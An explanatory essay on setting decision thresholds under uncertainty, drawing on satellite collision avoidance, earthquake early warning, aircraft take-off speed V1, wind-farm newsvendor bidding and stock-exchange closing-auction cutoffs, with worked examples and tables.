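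Ferrara and colleagues report that the network kept overall collision risk at least as low as waiting did. However, when they varied the weight given to propellant, the network moved less often than the waiting policy in dangerous encounters and more often in harmless ones. They also assume that a satellite can stay out of its usual position for a long time and that it has powerful chemical thrusters, though most satellites in low orbit have weaker ones. Their results support moving early when a threat is likely to persist, but do not show that operators should always do so.

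### What a low threshold costs

Many operators move a satellite when the probability of a collision is above 1 in 10,000. SpaceX, which runs the Starlink network of internet satellites, uses a threshold of 3 in 10 million and some rules based on distance. In a report to the US Federal Communications Commission, SpaceX (2026) counted 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, or more than 1,100 a day.

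Under the cost-loss rule, moving at a collision risk of 1 in 10,000 makes sense if a collision is at least 10,000 times as bad as a manoeuvre, and moving at 3 in 10 million makes sense only if it is more than 3 million times as bad. That could well be true, since a manoeuvre may take only a few grams of propellant, while debris from a collision can threaten other satellites for years. But almost every manoeuvre is unnecessary in hindsight. At a risk of exactly 3 in 10 million, a satellite would make about 3.3 million manoeuvres for each collision it avoided.

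A low threshold does not help if the warning is wrong or late. SpaceX lists 22 cases in the same six months in which a satellite failed to reduce the risk as intended. In 19 of them, the predictions of the other object's path were too poor or arrived too late. In the other three, the website that distributes the warnings was down. A satellite that gets no usable warning stays on its course by default.

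An operator that prefers to act early also needs to be able to act late. SpaceX's *Stargaze* describes an encounter in late 2025 between a Starlink satellite and another company's satellite, whose operator was not sharing its planned path. Until five hours beforehand, the two satellites were due to pass about 9,000 m apart. Then the other satellite manoeuvred, and the expected distance fell to about 60 m. SpaceX's tracking system detected the change, and the Starlink satellite planned its own manoeuvre within an hour. The company believes that it might not have avoided the risk if a person had had to approve the response. Five hours is enough time for a computer to work out a new plan, but an earthquake alert may leave only seconds.

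Waiting also helps only if someone sees the next update. In 2019, SpaceX decided not to move a Starlink satellite that had a 1 in 50,000 chance of hitting an ESA spacecraft. The risk later rose to more than 1 in 1,000, but a fault in the company's paging system kept the on-duty operator from seeing the messages about it, according to The Space Review. A plan based on backward induction would have included a second decision that SpaceX never made. An operator that is unsure whether its alerts will get through should include that risk when it compares waiting with acting now.

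Frequent manoeuvres also make a satellite's path harder for others to predict. Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, in *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, describe how Starlink worked before a joint test with NASA planned for 2024. Each satellite recalculated its path about every ten minutes, and once in its working orbit it typically manoeuvred within about five hours of settling on a plan. The Space Force checked for possible collisions only every eight hours, so another operator could plan around a path the Starlink satellite would no longer follow. If both satellites steer themselves, they might dodge into each other's way.

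The more often one operator moves its satellites, the more often others have to check their plans. They may have to wait until a Starlink satellite has moved, and then use more propellant themselves. An operator that weighs only its own propellant against its own collision risk ignores these effects on others and may set its threshold for moving too low. SpaceX reduces the problem by publishing its satellites' predicted paths every hour, and asks other operators to do the same.

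Operators can also agree in advance on who will move. Under an agreement with NASA, SpaceX makes all the avoidance manoeuvres, while NASA announces its own planned manoeuvres at least 24 hours ahead and does not change them. When another operator's satellite passes through Starlink's orbits, that operator usually has the first chance to move, well before the encounter, when a manoeuvre uses little fuel. SpaceX moves its own satellite later only if the risk is still too high.

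Without an agreement, whoever can decide later can leave the other party to act. Suppose one satellite operator has to commit 24 hours before an encounter and the other can wait until 12 hours before. Hejduk and colleagues point out that the second operator could always avoid manoeuvring by waiting, because the first would have to move to be safe. They proposed a shared service that checks new paths within a minute and lets each operator claim or refuse responsibility for an encounter. SpaceX built such a service, and NASA reports that one of its satellites used it to claim responsibility and then autonomously moved out of the way of a Starlink satellite.

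The service depends on operators choosing to take part. In December 2025, a satellite newly launched by the Chinese company CAS Space passed about 200 m from a Starlink satellite. A SpaceX executive complained that, as far as he knew, CAS Space had not coordinated beforehand. CAS Space denied responsibility and said it had followed the required launch procedure, according to heise online's *Dangerously Close*.

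## Setting the trigger in advance when only seconds are available

An official with two days before a storm can weigh the consequences again each time a new forecast arrives. Ten seconds' notice is too short for that, so someone has to weigh them beforehand and turn the result into a rule that a person or machine can apply at once. A complete rule has a signal to watch, a threshold for acting, an action, and a condition for calling the action off. For example, a railway might slow every train on a line when an earthquake alert predicts noticeable shaking there, and let them speed up again if no strong shaking follows.

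Whoever writes the rule in advance has time to consider what harm a false alarm would do and to test the threshold on past events. But they have to guess what kind of event will occur.

### How an earthquake alert works

An earthquake alert warns of shaking from an earthquake that has already begun. The fastest waves, called P-waves, travel at about 6 km per second and seldom shake the ground hard. The more damaging S-waves follow at about 3.5 km per second. The Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* (2025) describes how the system for the US West Coast uses this difference in speed. The sensors nearest the epicentre detect the P-waves and send their readings to processing centres. Software there estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude, works out which areas may shake strongly, and issues a message that phone apps and other services pass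 on.

S-waves take 20 seconds to travel 70 km. If detection and delivery take five seconds, a town at that distance gets 15 seconds of warning. A town 15 km away gets none, because the S-waves arrive after about four seconds.

### Why certainty comes too late

The US Geological Survey (USGS), which runs ShakeAlert, explains in *Earthquake Early Warning* (2019) that a big earthquake looks just like a small one in the first few seconds. An earthquake becomes large because the fault keeps breaking, and this takes time.

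*The limits of earthquake early warning* (Minson, Meier and colleagues, 2018) calculates the longest warning that is physically possible. It imagines a system that has no delays and always measures an earthquake's current size correctly, but can't predict when the fault will stop breaking. The system assumes only that an earthquake still gathering strength will last at least twice as long as it has so far. The model has duration grow with the cube root of seismic moment, a measure of an earthquake's size, so an earthquake lasts about 3.2 times as long for each extra unit of magnitude. A magnitude 5 earthquake lasts about one second and a magnitude 8 about 37, so the system needs about 18 seconds to recognise a magnitude 8.

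Shaking can be measured as a percentage of the acceleration due to gravity, where 2% is light and 20% is very strong. If someone 100 km from an earthquake wants an alert whenever 2% is likely, the system has to wait about four seconds, until it can tell that the earthquake will reach magnitude 6.7. The S-waves arrive after 29 seconds, which leaves about 25 seconds of warning. Someone 65 km away who wants an alert only when 10% is likely must wait until the system recognises a magnitude 8. By then, the S-waves are less than a second away.

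The next table shows the warning San Francisco would get if a magnitude 8 earthquake began far to the north and broke southwards along the San Andreas fault. Seismologists regard this as close to the best case for early warning.

| Shaking that triggers the alert | Time of alert after the start | Magnitude so far | Warning before that level of shaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 s | 7.0 | 48 s |
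| 5% | 38 s | 7.4 | 33 s |
| 10% | 54 s | 7.6 | 19 s |
| 20% | 67 s | 7.7 | 8 s |

A resident who takes cover at the 2% alert has about 55 seconds before the very strong shaking arrives. However, the fault is more likely to stop breaking than to go on to magnitude 8, so taking cover this early will usually prove unnecessary. A resident who waits for the 20% alert has eight seconds, and a real system would use up some of that time.

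Most places would get less warning than San Francisco does in this example. *Investigating the potential effectiveness of earthquake early warning across Europe* looked at sites where an earthquake would produce shaking of at least 10%. With the alert set at that level, under 1% of those sites would typically get any warning, and 19% would in the most favourable case.

Other researchers are more hopeful about estimating an earthquake's size from its first seconds. Diego Melgar found that larger earthquakes grow faster early on, and could pick out the damaging ones from their first 20 seconds, according to HSToday, though that is still too long for a town 65 km from the epicentre. *Improving the Rapidity of Magnitude Estimation for Earthquake Early Warning Systems* describes a method for Japan's high-speed trains that makes better magnitude estimates from early P-waves and cut missed warnings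 by about 21% on past data.

Lowering the threshold doesn't always produce an earlier alert. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* replayed Türkiye's magnitude 7.8 earthquake of February 2023 and found that alerts for weak and for light shaking came at almost the same moment. Close to the epicentre, even an alert for moderate shaking came hardly any later.

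### Choosing the threshold

An earthquake warning system that knew an earthquake's final size at once would still make many mistakes, because the shaking at any one place typically differs from the prediction by a factor of about two in either direction. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019) tested an imaginary system with this advantage by applying that spread to 10 million simulated earthquakes scattered across California, and to 480,000 years of simulated earthquakes near four of its cities. The balance of correct, false and missed alerts was similar in all five cases.

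Suppose a user suffers damage when shaking reaches 20%. Sending an alert only when the predicted shaking is at least 20% catches only 28% of the damaging earthquakes. Most of those it misses are smaller earthquakes that shake the site harder than predicted. Of every 100 earthquakes predicted to produce exactly 20% at a site, about 50 will exceed it. For every such 100, there will be about 1,000 earthquakes one magnitude smaller at the same distance, each predicted to produce about 10%. About 160 of these will also exceed 20%, but none will trigger an alert.

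A lower threshold catches more of these earthquakes at the price of more false alerts, so the best choice depends on what the action costs. Let h be the share of damaging earthquakes that the system catches, p the share of alerts that prove correct, and r the preventable damage divided by the cost of acting. Rearranged, Minson and colleagues' formula for the share of preventable losses that the user avoids is

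h × (1 − 1/(p × r)).

The table applies it to their results for the 10 million earthquakes. The first column is the lowest probability of damaging shaking at which the system sends an alert. The values in the last three columns are approximate.

| Alert at a probability of | Damaging earthquakes caught | False alerts, share of all alerts | Losses avoided, r = 100 | Losses avoided, r = 5 | Losses avoided, r = 2 |
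|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 84% | 79% | 80% | 4% | −116% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 70% | 71% | 24% | −49% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 31% | 28% | 20% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 6% | 2% | 2% | 1% |

Taking cover under a desk takes a few seconds and may prevent a serious injury, so r is large, and the person does best with the lowest threshold in the table even though four in five alerts will be false. A printing firm that loses $200 by stopping its presses and $1,000 if they jam has an r of 5 and does best with a threshold of 0.1. If stopping a plant costs half as much as the damage it prevents, r is 2, and a threshold of 0.1 would leave the owner worse off than having no alerts. The cost-loss rule is consistent with this pattern, giving thresholds of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.5 for the three cases.

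For some actions, even a high threshold may not be worthwhile. An emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor costs more than $250 million and shortens the reactor's life. Minson and colleagues doubt that early warning is a good way to protect nuclear plants.

The threshold also depends on when and how quickly the action can be cancelled. A train operator can slow down on a weak alert and resume normal speed if nothing happens, so a false alarm delays the train by a few minutes. If restarting took half a day, the operator would need a much higher threshold.

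### How ShakeAlert has performed

California's public alerts follow the low-threshold strategy. According to Earthquake Warning California, the state's MyShake app sends an alert for earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more wherever the predicted shaking is at least weak. The wireless messages that reach phones without the app require at least magnitude 5.0 and light shaking.

*Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system* (Lux, Smith and colleagues, 2024) covers October 2019 to September 2023. ShakeAlert reported 95 events of magnitude 4.5 or more, and 94 of them were real earthquakes. It placed three others more than 100 km from where they happened, and produced no solution for four, all at the edge of its network. The Congressional Research Service counts 12 missed earthquakes, including those whose magnitude the system underestimated. The 41 public alerts in that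 period were for earthquakes that did little damage, so the record is a poor guide to how ShakeAlert would perform in a disaster.

Alert delivery is a weak point. The wireless messages often arrived after the shaking had started, while app alerts usually took less than five seconds to arrive. *Quantitative evaluations of earthquake early warning performance* (Saunders and Wald, 2025) compared the times at which ShakeAlert published its messages with reports from the public. Many people reported less warning than those times implied, a late alert, or no alert at all.

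On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert issued an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. The USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces the false alert to bad data from five stations. Faulty communications between Reno and the processing centres corrupted the readings from three of them, a fourth had a broken seismometer, and the fifth picked up city noise. The software's safeguards against such signals were not enough. Agreement between several stations is good evidence only if they are unlikely to fail together, and three of these shared a fault. Waiting for more stations would make this kind of error rarer but would also shorten every real warning.

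ShakeAlert's operators cancelled the alert about an hour later, according to FOX Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen*. That delay hardly matters to someone who took cover for a minute, but it could be expensive for a factory whose rule is to stay shut until the alert is withdrawn.

### Whether false alarms erode trust

Science News' *False alarms may be a necessary part of earthquake early warnings* raises the main objection to low thresholds, that false alarms undermine confidence in any warning system. The calculations above assume that everyone who gets an alert acts on it, so they no longer hold if people stop responding.

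Little direct evidence exists on how people respond to repeated false alarms about earthquakes. Minson and colleagues found no robust research on what the public wants from early warning, but they suggest that unnecessary alerts might serve as drills. In June 2026, a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Mendocino County set off alerts on more than a million phones, many of them in places where people felt nothing. ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026) reports that a USGS scientist called this good practice for a major earthquake. But he works for the agency that sends the alerts, and nobody has shown that people who have taken cover needlessly several times will do it faster the next time, or at all.

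For taking cover, with r at 100, alerts at a probability of 0.1 avoid 71% of losses if everyone responds, compared with 28% for alerts at 0.5. Even if everyone would act on the rarer alerts, the lower threshold remains better unless false alarms lead about 60% of people to ignore its alerts. The margin is much smaller for more burdensome actions. At r = 5, the lower threshold avoids 24% of losses and the higher one 20%, so losing one user in five would cancel the advantage.

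An alert for an earthquake too weak to feel may also do less harm than one for an earthquake that never happened. After the Nevada error, California lawmakers demanded an explanation from the USGS (Graff, 2025, *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*). Automatic equipment responds the same way to the hundredth alert as to the first, but its owner can still disconnect it.

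### The speed after which an airliner must take off

Airline pilots use a prepared rule on every take-off. An accelerating aircraft eventually reaches a speed at which it can no longer stop on the runway, so the crew calculates a speed called V1 before the flight. Under the US legal definition in eCFR's *Abbreviations and symbols*, V1 is the highest speed at which the pilot can take the first action to stop, such as braking, and still stop within the available distance. It is also the lowest speed at which the aircraft can lose its most critical engine and still take off safely.

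The crew stops if an engine fails before V1 and continues on the remaining power if it fails after. *Takeoff* (2010), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the manufacturer to determine take-off speeds for each weight, altitude and temperature. V1 must allow for the time a pilot needs to recognise the failure and react, so a pilot who is still deciding at V1 is too late to stop.

The rule assumes that an aircraft past V1 can fly. On 8 March 2017, an MD-83 carrying 116 people reached V1 (158 mph) about 5,000 feet along a 7,500-foot runway at Ypsilanti, Michigan. When the captain pulled back on the controls, the nose did not rise. He abandoned the take-off 12 seconds after V1, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway at about 115 mph. One passenger had a minor injury. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that gusts had jammed part of the tail while the aircraft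 was parked, and that the crew had no way to detect it. The NTSB's *Rejected takeoff and runway excursion at Willow Run Airport, Ypsilanti, Michigan* calls the captain's decision to break the rule "timely and appropriate".

V1 allows for the loss of an engine's power, but not for the damage an engine may do as it comes off the wing. When UPS Flight 2976 took off from Louisville in November 2025, its left engine and the structure holding it tore away just after the nose came up, and a fire broke out. *NTSB hearing will probe cause of fiery UPS jet crash* (Rose, 2026) reports that the cargo plane climbed only 30 feet before it crashed, and that 15 people died. By the time of a hearing in May 2026, the NTSB had not determined the cause, and it is unclear whether the crew could have done anything better.

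Pilots' judgment after V1 is often poor, so these cases are weak grounds for relying on it. NLR, the Dutch aerospace laboratory, concluded that crews should not have made 44% of the high-speed rejections it studied, and that pilots have difficulty recognising when an aircraft is unsafe to fly. Of the 97 accidents and incidents in ICAO's training guide *Takeoff Safety*, 55% involved a rejection that began above V1. These are only the cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often a late rejection ends safely. Engine trouble prompted only 21% of the 97, so most of these crews were not dealing with the event V1 was designed for.

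One remedy is to write separate instructions for other foreseeable events. A burst tyre, for instance, weakens the brakes, so the aircraft needs more runway to stop than the calculation allows. SKYbrary's *Rejected Takeoff* reports that Airbus therefore advises crews to continue after a single tyre failure if they are within 20 knots of V1 and see no other damage. For any other problem at high speed, the guidance is to stop only if there are clear signs that continuing would endanger the flight.

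Airports can also prepare for cases that no instruction covers. The airport at Ypsilanti added a 1,000-foot safety area beyond the runway between 2006 and 2009. The MD-83 crossed 950 feet of it before hitting a fence, and the NTSB's *Undetectable Flight Control Malfunction Cause of Jetliner Runway Excursion* (2019) credits the safety area with helping to prevent serious injuries.

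## Choosing how much to commit at a trading cutoff

Unlike a pilot at V1, who can only stop or go, a trader at a cutoff can choose any quantity. A wind farm owner may have to sell tomorrow's output by noon, before anyone can know how strong the wind will be. The owner will almost certainly sell something, so the decision is how many megawatt-hours (MWh) to offer.

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a street seller who orders the day's papers without knowing how many people will buy one. Leftover copies are worthless by evening, and running out means lost sales. In 1888 the economist Francis Edgeworth used similar mathematics to work out how much cash a bank should hold to cover unpredictable withdrawals.

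### The newsvendor rule

Suppose the farm's output in one hour tomorrow is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 MWh, and the day-ahead price is 50 per MWh. If the farm produces more than it sold, it gets only 40 per MWh for the surplus, 10 less than the day-ahead price. If it produces less, it has to buy the missing power at 80 per MWh, so it loses 30 on each missing MWh.

Let q be the offer and F(q) the probability that output will be below it. If the owner offers one more MWh, the wind covers it with probability 1 − F(q), which saves 10. With probability F(q) the wind doesn't cover it, which costs 30. A larger offer therefore helps as long as 10 × (1 − F(q)) is more than 30 × F(q). The best offer is the point at which the two are equal:

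F(q) = cost of too little / (cost of too little + cost of too much) = 10/(10 + 30) = 0.25.

The owner should offer the 25% quantile of output, the amount that output has a one-in-four chance of falling below. Here that is 25 MWh. This is the same as applying the cost-loss rule to each MWh in turn.

The expected loss, compared with selling exactly what the farm turns out to produce, is 10(100 − q)²/200 + 30q²/200. The table gives this loss for five offers.

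| Offer, MWh | Expected loss from unsold power | Expected loss from missing power | Total | Revenue if there is no wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| 10 | 405 | 15 | 420 | −300 |
| 25 | 281 | 94 | 375 | −750 |
| 50 | 125 | 375 | 500 | −1,500 |
| 100 | 0 | 1,500 | 1,500 | −3,000 |

An owner who offers the average output of 50 MWh does no better than one who sells nothing in advance. But small errors add little to the expected loss, which is 395 for an offer of 15 or 35 MWh, only 20 more than for the best offer.

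Farms that sell together can commit to more than they would separately. If two such farms have independent outputs and settle their combined surplus or shortfall, the rule gives a joint offer of about 71 MWh instead of a total of 50 from separate offers, and their expected loss falls from 750 to about 529. In practice, neighbouring farms would save less because they share much of their weather. *Value-oriented forecast reconciliation for renewables in electricity markets* (2025) models such a group as a cooperative newsvendor game.

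### Recourse after noon

The costs of 10 and 30 depend on what the owner can still do after the day-ahead market closes. If the owner can buy missing power in the intraday market at 65 instead of 80, the owner loses 15 on each missing MWh. The rule then gives a ratio of 10/25, so the best offer rises to 40 MWh and the expected loss falls to 300. If better options after the close halved both original costs, the expected loss would halve too, but the best offer would stay at 25 MWh because it depends only on the ratio of the two costs.

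Intraday trading seldom removes the whole difference, because the owner still relies on a forecast, though a newer one. The transmission system operator, the company that keeps the grid in balance, settles the rest at an imbalance price. Under a two-price scheme, it pays less for a surplus than it charges for a shortfall, as in the example. *Day-Ahead Bidding Strategies for Wind Farm Operators under a One-Price Balancing Scheme* (2025) shows how much the problem changes when the two prices are equal.

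Let P be the day-ahead price, B the single imbalance price and Y the output. The farm's revenue is

Pq + B(Y − q) = BY + (P − B)q.

The offer q appears only in the last term, so the wind forecast no longer affects the best offer. An owner who cares only about the average should offer full capacity if P is above the expected imbalance price and nothing if it is below.

Such a rule is much more fragile than the newsvendor rule. Suppose P is 50 and the imbalance price will be 20 with probability 0.8 and 160 with probability 0.2, an average of 48. The owner should offer all 100 MWh, for an average gain of 200 over offering nothing. But if the probability of the high price is actually 0.22, the average is 50.8 and the owner should offer nothing. An owner who offered all 100 MWh would lose 11,000 if the day was windless and the imbalance price was 160. According to the study of one-price bidding,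 price forecasts are hard to make a day ahead and can lead owners into the wrong position. Its aim is therefore to find bids that earn a high expected profit while limiting this risk.

A large producer also moves the imbalance price, which makes extreme offers less attractive. Suppose each MWh of the farm's own shortfall raises the price by k, and each MWh of surplus lowers it by k. Setting the derivative of expected revenue to zero gives

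q = average output + (P − expected B)/(2k).

With k at 0.1, the best offer is 50 + 2/0.2 = 60 MWh instead of 100, and the wind forecast matters again.

### Learned bidding

Researchers have begun to train software to make these offers. *Learn to Bid as a Price-Maker Wind Power Producer* (2025) simulates a producer with the wind capacity of part of Germany, about 20 of the country's 68 gigawatts (GW), which is enough for its bids to change prices. The simulation uses the market's past bids to recalculate the day-ahead price for any offer the producer might have made. It also estimates how strongly the imbalance price responded to the total imbalance each day. This kind of simulation holds other traders' bids fixed, so it can't show how they would respond if a large producer changed its strategy.

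*The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024* (2025) describes a stricter test. Every day, contestants had to submit a forecast and a day-ahead bid for about 3.6 GW of British wind and solar capacity. Because they bid before each day's weather was known, they couldn't tune their methods on the days being scored.

*A Hybrid Strategy for Probabilistic Forecasting and Trading of Aggregated Wind-Solar Power* (2025) found that the average gap between day-ahead and imbalance prices followed a regular pattern through the day, although the gap in any particular hour was uncertain. Its method combined the expected gap with a single-number forecast of output. The researchers also tried training the forecasting model on trading revenue instead of accuracy. This raised revenue in their case studies because the market rules made errors in one direction more expensive, and the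 model learned to err in the other direction. The forecasts of a model trained this way reflect the costs of one market, so its owner would have to retrain it if the settlement rules changed.

### Planning for several outcomes at once

The newsvendor formula handles one quantity and two fixed costs. An owner with a battery has a harder problem, because energy discharged at 18:00 is no longer there at 19:00, so the day's offers depend on one another. Two-stage stochastic programming is the general method. The first stage contains everything the owner must fix at noon. The second contains the recourse, such as charging the battery or buying power, which can differ with the outcome. With x as the first-stage decision, c(x) as its cost and p(s) as the probability of outcome s, the program finds

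min { c(x) + Σ p(s) Q(x, s) },

where Q(x, s) is the lowest cost of recourse if the owner chose x and s then happens. The same x has to serve in every outcome. Without that condition, the program would pick a different offer for each outcome, as if the owner already knew the wind.

A computer usually works with a short list of possible outcomes, called scenarios. If the owner replaces the full range of output with five scenarios of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 MWh, each with probability 0.2, the best offer is 30 MWh. Over the true range of output, that offer has an expected loss of 380, only 5 more than the lowest possible.

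The wind example also shows how the value of the stochastic solution differs from the value of perfect information. An owner who plans only for the average output offers 50 MWh and expects to lose 500. Planning for the whole range of outputs lowers the expected loss to 375. The difference of 125 is the value of the stochastic solution, which the owner can gain at noon with a better calculation and no new data. An owner who knew the output would lose nothing, so the value of perfect information is a further 375, which no calculation can recover.

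### The last ten minutes of a stock exchange

US stock exchanges set each day's closing price in an auction at 4:00 p.m., but orders become binding several minutes earlier. *Price Impact in Closing Auctions, Opening Auctions, and Continuous Markets* (Goyal, Jegadeesh and Wu, 2026) reports that closing auctions account for about 10% of daily trading. A market-on-close order trades at whatever price the auction produces, while a limit-on-close order trades only at a stated price or better.

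A fund that wants the closing price may have to place its order before it knows how many shares it needs. Suppose it will need between 40,000 and 60,000 shares, with every number equally likely. Each share it lacks will cost 6 cents extra the next morning, and each surplus share will lose 3 cents. Under the newsvendor rule, the fund should order 6/(6 + 3), or two thirds, of the way up the range, which is about 53,300 shares.

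The table shows when orders become final on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and on its rival Nasdaq.

| Eastern time | NYSE | Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|
| Before 3:50 | Traders can enter, change and cancel on-close orders | Same |
| 3:50 | Entry of on-close orders ends, with exceptions; imbalance data start, with updates as often as every second | Changes and cancellations end, but entry continues; imbalance data start, every 10 seconds |
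| 3:55 | | Entry of market-on-close orders ends; data every second, now with indicative prices |
| 3:58 | | Entry of limit-on-close orders ends |
| 3:59:00 | Changes and cancellations of D Orders end | |
| 3:59:50 | Entry of D Orders ends | |
| 4:00 | Auction | Auction; entry of imbalance-only orders ends |

The imbalance is the number of shares on one side of the auction that have no match on the other. Both exchanges publish its size and direction, along with the number of shares already matched and a reference price. From 3:55, Nasdaq also publishes two indicative prices, which estimate where the auction would clear at that moment with and without orders from ordinary trading.

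A Nasdaq trader can study the imbalance data for five minutes before sending a market-on-close order. On the NYSE, the cutoff for ordinary orders and the first imbalance data both come at 3:50, so a trader using these orders normally has to commit before seeing that data.

The NYSE makes an exception when the imbalance at 3:50 is unusually large: traders may then enter on-close orders on the opposite side until 4:00 (Castaneda-Dawkins and Bazinas, *The NYSE Significant Imbalance*, 2024). The imbalance must be worth at least $200,000 and equal at least a set share of the stock's 20-day average closing volume. That share is 30% for stocks in the S&P 500, 50% for medium-sized and small companies in the S&P 400 and S&P 600, and 70% for all others. An imbalance of 35,000 shares at $10, in a stock that averages 100,000 shares at the close, would qualify only if the stock were in the S&P 500. The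 exchange announces such an imbalance at 3:50 and doesn't update the announcement (SEC, *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change*, 2024).

In the rule's first week, the exchange flagged no more than 151 stocks on an ordinary day and 435 on the last day of the month. A trader therefore can't count on this exception for any particular stock.

D Orders, which floor brokers enter for their clients, are the main way to act late on the NYSE. They are limit orders with an undisclosed price up to which the client is willing to trade. Until this year, brokers could enter and cancel them until ten seconds before the close. A rule change filed on 31 July 2026 moved the cancellation cutoff to one minute before the close but did not change the entry cutoff, according to PRIA's *NYSE Smooths Out Auction Imbalances with Quick Rule Tweaks* (2026). Brokers can now enter D Orders but not cancel them during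 the 50 seconds between the two cutoffs. The change makes earlier orders more reliable, but it may also encourage traders to submit their orders later, since an order sent at 3:59:45 can use 45 seconds more information than one that became final at 3:59.

### Before and after the order becomes final

An automated trader should settle the total quantity and the worst acceptable price before 3:50, because it can't correct either afterwards. A market-on-close order gives it very little protection on price. Nasdaq allows the auction to clear outside the best current bid and offer by up to 10% of the share price or 50 cents, whichever is greater. The NYSE publishes a price at which the whole imbalance could trade. When buyers outnumber sellers, this is the highest the closing price could be, according to a March 2026 notice in the Federal Register. But the NYSE first publishes it at 3:50, too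 late for an ordinary order.

A limit order protects the trader's price but may not execute. Lichoulas (2025), in *NYSE Closing Auction*, calculates how often closing prices have met a given limit. At 3:00 p.m., there is a 79% chance that the closing price will be at least 99.8% of the current price, so a seller who sets a limit 0.2% below the market can expect the close to fall below it about one day in five. Even when the price reaches the limit, the order may not execute because other orders may have priority.

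The program also needs a rule for an order the exchange hasn't acknowledged. If it sends a market-on-close order to Nasdaq at 3:49:59, gets no reply and sends another at 3:50:01, the exchange may accept both, and the program can't cancel either one. It should check the status of the first order before it sends a second.

Once the cutoff has passed, the program should treat the committed shares as fixed and choose among its remaining options. It can trade in the ordinary market until 4:00 or carry part of the position overnight. On Nasdaq, it can enter a limit-on-close order until 3:58, although the exchange will adjust a limit that is more aggressive than its earlier reference prices. After 3:58, the only auction orders it can still enter are imbalance-only orders, which may not trade. In an example from Nasdaq, a seller enters such an order at $9.95. The exchange moves it to the best offer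 at 4:00, which is $10.15, so it does not trade when the auction clears at $10.00. NYSE (2021) describes a similar order that ranks behind almost all other orders in the auction.

The NYSE's 2021 rules still allowed traders to cancel on-close orders after 3:50 p.m. to correct a genuine error. The exchange has since proposed to reject all such requests, according to Eventus' *NYSE proposing rule change to longstanding market on close*. A program should treat 3:50 as final either way, because a change of mind was never a valid reason to cancel.

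### How prices and orders behave near the cutoff

Goyal and colleagues studied auctions from 2012 to 2021 and found that NYSE prices jumped in the direction of the imbalance within a minute of its first announcement. The imbalance was usually largest when the exchange first published it, then shrank as other traders responded. *Dynamical regularities of US equities opening and closing auctions* (Challet and Gourianov, 2018) found that the indicative price also tends to reverse its earlier moves, for the same reason. A program that assumed the first imbalance would last until 4:00 would often overreact.

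Many traders wait until shortly before the cutoff to enter their orders. In September 2025, D Orders made up about 60% of the orders waiting for the NYSE close in S&P 500 stocks, and brokers sent more than 60% of them after 3:57:30 p.m. The share arriving in the last ten seconds before the cutoff rose from 4.45% in August 2024 to 13.4% a year later, as brokers switched to software that enters the orders automatically. Lichoulas, who works for the exchange, presents the rise as a success for that software.

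Hu and Murphy (2020), in *Vestigial Tails?*, see late orders as harmful to other traders. In data from 2011 to 2018, the NYSE's indicative price before 3:55 differed from the final price by more than 1.05% on average, compared with 0.10% on Nasdaq. When the NYSE began counting D Orders at 3:55, the imbalance changed direction in one auction out of six. About two thirds of the price change in an NYSE closing auction had reversed by the next morning's opening auction, compared with one third on Nasdaq, which suggests that many NYSE closing prices were temporarily too high or too low.

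When the NYSE closed its trading floor for two months during the pandemic in 2020, D Orders stopped, and the volume matched by 3:55 rose from 56% to 84% of the final total. It fell back when the floor reopened. The NYSE now includes D Orders in its imbalance figures from 3:50, so the early figures should be better than they were in 2018, though they still can't include orders that brokers haven't sent.

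### Prices that move with the order

The newsvendor rule assumes that each extra unit costs the same however much the agent commits. In a closing auction, though, a large order changes the price of every share it buys. Goyal and colleagues estimate that an imbalance equal to 1% of a stock's average daily volume moves the closing price by 0.177%, and that the effect grows with the square root of the imbalance. An order four times as large therefore moves the price twice as far, which makes the total cost of that price movement eight times as high. An earlier linear model put the effect of a 1% order at only 0.0235%.

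Suppose a trader expects a stock to be worth 0.30% more tomorrow than it would close at without the trader's order. If the trader buys x% of daily volume in an otherwise balanced auction, the profit is proportional to

x × (0.30 − 0.177√x).

The profit is highest when x is about 1.3 and falls to zero at about 2.9, which is where a trader who kept buying until the price looked fair would end up. A trader who ignored the effect would buy as much as possible. *Closing auctions* (Jegadeesh and Wu, 2022) found that the temporary part of the price change takes three to five days to fade, so a buyer can't expect to sell at the same inflated price a week later.

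Some funds can't fix the size of their order in advance. A fund that promises twice an index's daily return and has assets of 100 needs 200 of exposure. If the index rises 5%, its assets grow to 110 and its exposure to 210, so it has to buy 10 more to reach 220. If its own buying pushes the index up by another 0.5%, it has to buy 11 instead of 10. *Preying on Leveraged ETFs* (2026) reports that managers usually submit limit orders and revise them as the indicative price changes. After hours, they trade whatever the auction couldn't absorb, but the closing price still determines the amount.

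A simulated trader may have more freedom than a real one. In *Learning Optimal Liquidation with Closing Auctions* (2026), a learning agent sees the other traders' final update and can then place a last order or cancel earlier ones. On the NYSE or Nasdaq, it would lose the right to cancel before it saw the final orders, so a strategy learned in such a simulation might rely on late cancellations that the exchange would reject.

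### Rare outcomes and large losses

The wind farm's offer depends on one point of the forecast, the level that output has a 25% chance of falling below. Suppose the forecast leaves out a 10% chance that a fault cuts output to zero. The best offer is then about 17 MWh, with an expected loss of 400. An owner who still offers 25 MWh expects to lose 412.5, only 12.5 more.

Ignoring the chance of a fault costs more when one kind of error is much worse than the other. If each missing MWh loses 190 instead of 30, the rule gives the 5% quantile, or 5 MWh. With the same 10% chance of a fault, the owner should offer nothing, and offering 5 MWh costs an expected 72.5. Forecasts are also least reliable this far from the average, since a record of 200 comparable days contains only about ten below the 5% quantile.

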